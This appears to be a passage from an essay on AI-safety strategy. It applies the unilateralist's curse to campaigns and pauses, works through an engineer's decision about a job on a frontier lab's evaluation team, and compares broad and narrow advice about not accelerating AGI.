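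The unilateralist's curse can apply to a campaign too. Suppose five groups consider running angry advertisements that would make AI safety a cause of one political party. If that would be a mistake and each group independently has a 20% chance of approving it, the chance that somebody runs them is again 67%, and the result affects all the others. The curse is weaker for an open letter that needs 1,000 signatures, because no single group can supply them. It is also weaker when others can correct a mistake, for example by publishing a calmer argument the next week.

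Restraint has the opposite problem, because any one developer can spoil a pause that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their formula also covers such cases. If a pause would be good but each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one refuses is 67%. The curse is therefore a reason to consult others before doing or refusing anything that binds the rest, but not always a reason for caution about AI.

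### An engineer decides about a job

Suppose a frontier developer offers an engineer a job on its evaluation team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. She fears AGI and doesn't want to speed it up. A nonprofit evaluator would also hire her.

She begins by listing what would change if she accepted. Her tests might be better than those of the person the company would otherwise hire. The results might help the company to train stronger models. Her presence might make the company look safer than it is, and she would give up what she could have done at the nonprofit. With invented units of risk reduction, she puts a range on each effect. Then she works out how the ranges would change if the company gave good or bad answers to a few questions:

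| Effect of accepting | Before she asks | After good answers | After bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests | 0 to +6 | +3 to +6 | 0 to +1 |
| Help with training stronger models | −3 to −0.2 | −1 to −0.2 | −3 to −1 |
| Undeserved reputation for safety | −2 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 | −2 to −0.5 |
| Work she gives up at the nonprofit | −3 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −3 to −1 |
| Total | −8 to +5.8 | +0.5 to +5.8 | −8 to −1.5 |

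Before she asks anything, the total effect could easily be good or bad. (Adding up all the worst cases, or all the best ones, exaggerates the range a little, because they are unlikely to all happen at once.) She can't determine whether AGI should come sooner or later, but she can ask whether a test has ever delayed a release, whether the training team sees the full results, what she may publish, and whether the nonprofit could get the same access. The whole range becomes positive if the answers are good and negative if they are bad.

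When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he publicly listed his disagreements with the company so that people wouldn't mistake his joining for full approval. He also saw the job partly as a way to learn whether he should be doing it. The engineer could do the same by taking the job for a year, provided she first writes down what would make her leave. For example, she might leave if the company released a model that had failed a test and gave no public explanation, or if it put her team under the people who train the models.

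The other policies add further checks. Conjecture's standard of proof applies to people who advance capabilities on purpose, so it covers her only if the company wants the tests mainly for training. Her moral constraints rule out signing an agreement that would stop her from criticising the company after she leaves. If the company is making similar offers to many safety-minded engineers, she should consider whether one more engineer would be useful. If four people like her have already turned the job down, she should find out why before concluding that they all misjudged it.

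If the answers are mixed, her range will still cross zero, and neither choice would be a mistake on the evidence she has. She could reasonably choose the nonprofit because its work carries less risk of helping to train stronger models, or the company because she would learn more there, but she should recognize that this reason, not the calculation, decided it.

### Broad and narrow advice

An adviser can make the engineer's problem easier by naming a specific kind of act to avoid. For example, the adviser could say "Do not publish efficiency gains (methods that let people train or run a model with less computing) that have no safety use." If the adviser says only "Do not accelerate AGI," she has to work out which of her options accelerate AGI, by how much, and whether that is bad.

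| | "Do not accelerate AGI" | "Do not publish efficiency gains that have no safety use" |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Research, jobs, purchases, investments and perhaps some safety work | Papers and code that cut the cost of computing |
| Length of any delay | Mostly guesswork | Limited by how soon somebody else publishes the method |
| What people give up | Possibly a career's worth of influence | Credit for a result, and savings for smaller laboratories |
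| Likely reactions | Arguments with employers, voters and politicians | Arguments with a few colleagues and journals |

A researcher usually knows when she has made training cheaper, because she set out to measure it. She keeps her job and whatever influence it gives her. Scientific journals have accepted similar limits before. Bostrom and colleagues describe in their draft how a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for easily misused findings, after two studies that some people thought might help to make biological weapons.

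The narrow advice may not achieve much. Suppose a method cuts the computing needed for training by 20%, which lets existing computers do 25% more training. If effective computing power doubles every six months, the gain equals about two months of progress. But if growth is exponential and somebody else publishes the method well before AGI arrives, keeping it secret does not delay AGI. A company that keeps a method to itself can still use it, so secrecy slows only its rivals. That may give the company more time for precautions, or it may only give it more power.

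"No safety use" needs a definition too. Cheaper computing lets a company run more monitors on its AI agents, so under a loose definition every efficiency gain has a safety use and the advice rules nothing out. Under a stricter definition, a researcher could publish only if she named a safety project that needs the method and someone outside her team agreed.

People can investigate these objections. Researchers who withhold a method could leave a sealed, dated description of it with a trusted outsider, much as physicists in the 1940s sent papers to journals that agreed not to print them. If other teams published 30 out of 40 such methods within four months, advisers would know that secrecy usually delays others very little. If most were still unknown after three years, the advice to withhold would be worth extending to other kinds of results. Nobody can run a similar check on "do not accelerate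 AGI", because it covers too many different acts to have a single track record.
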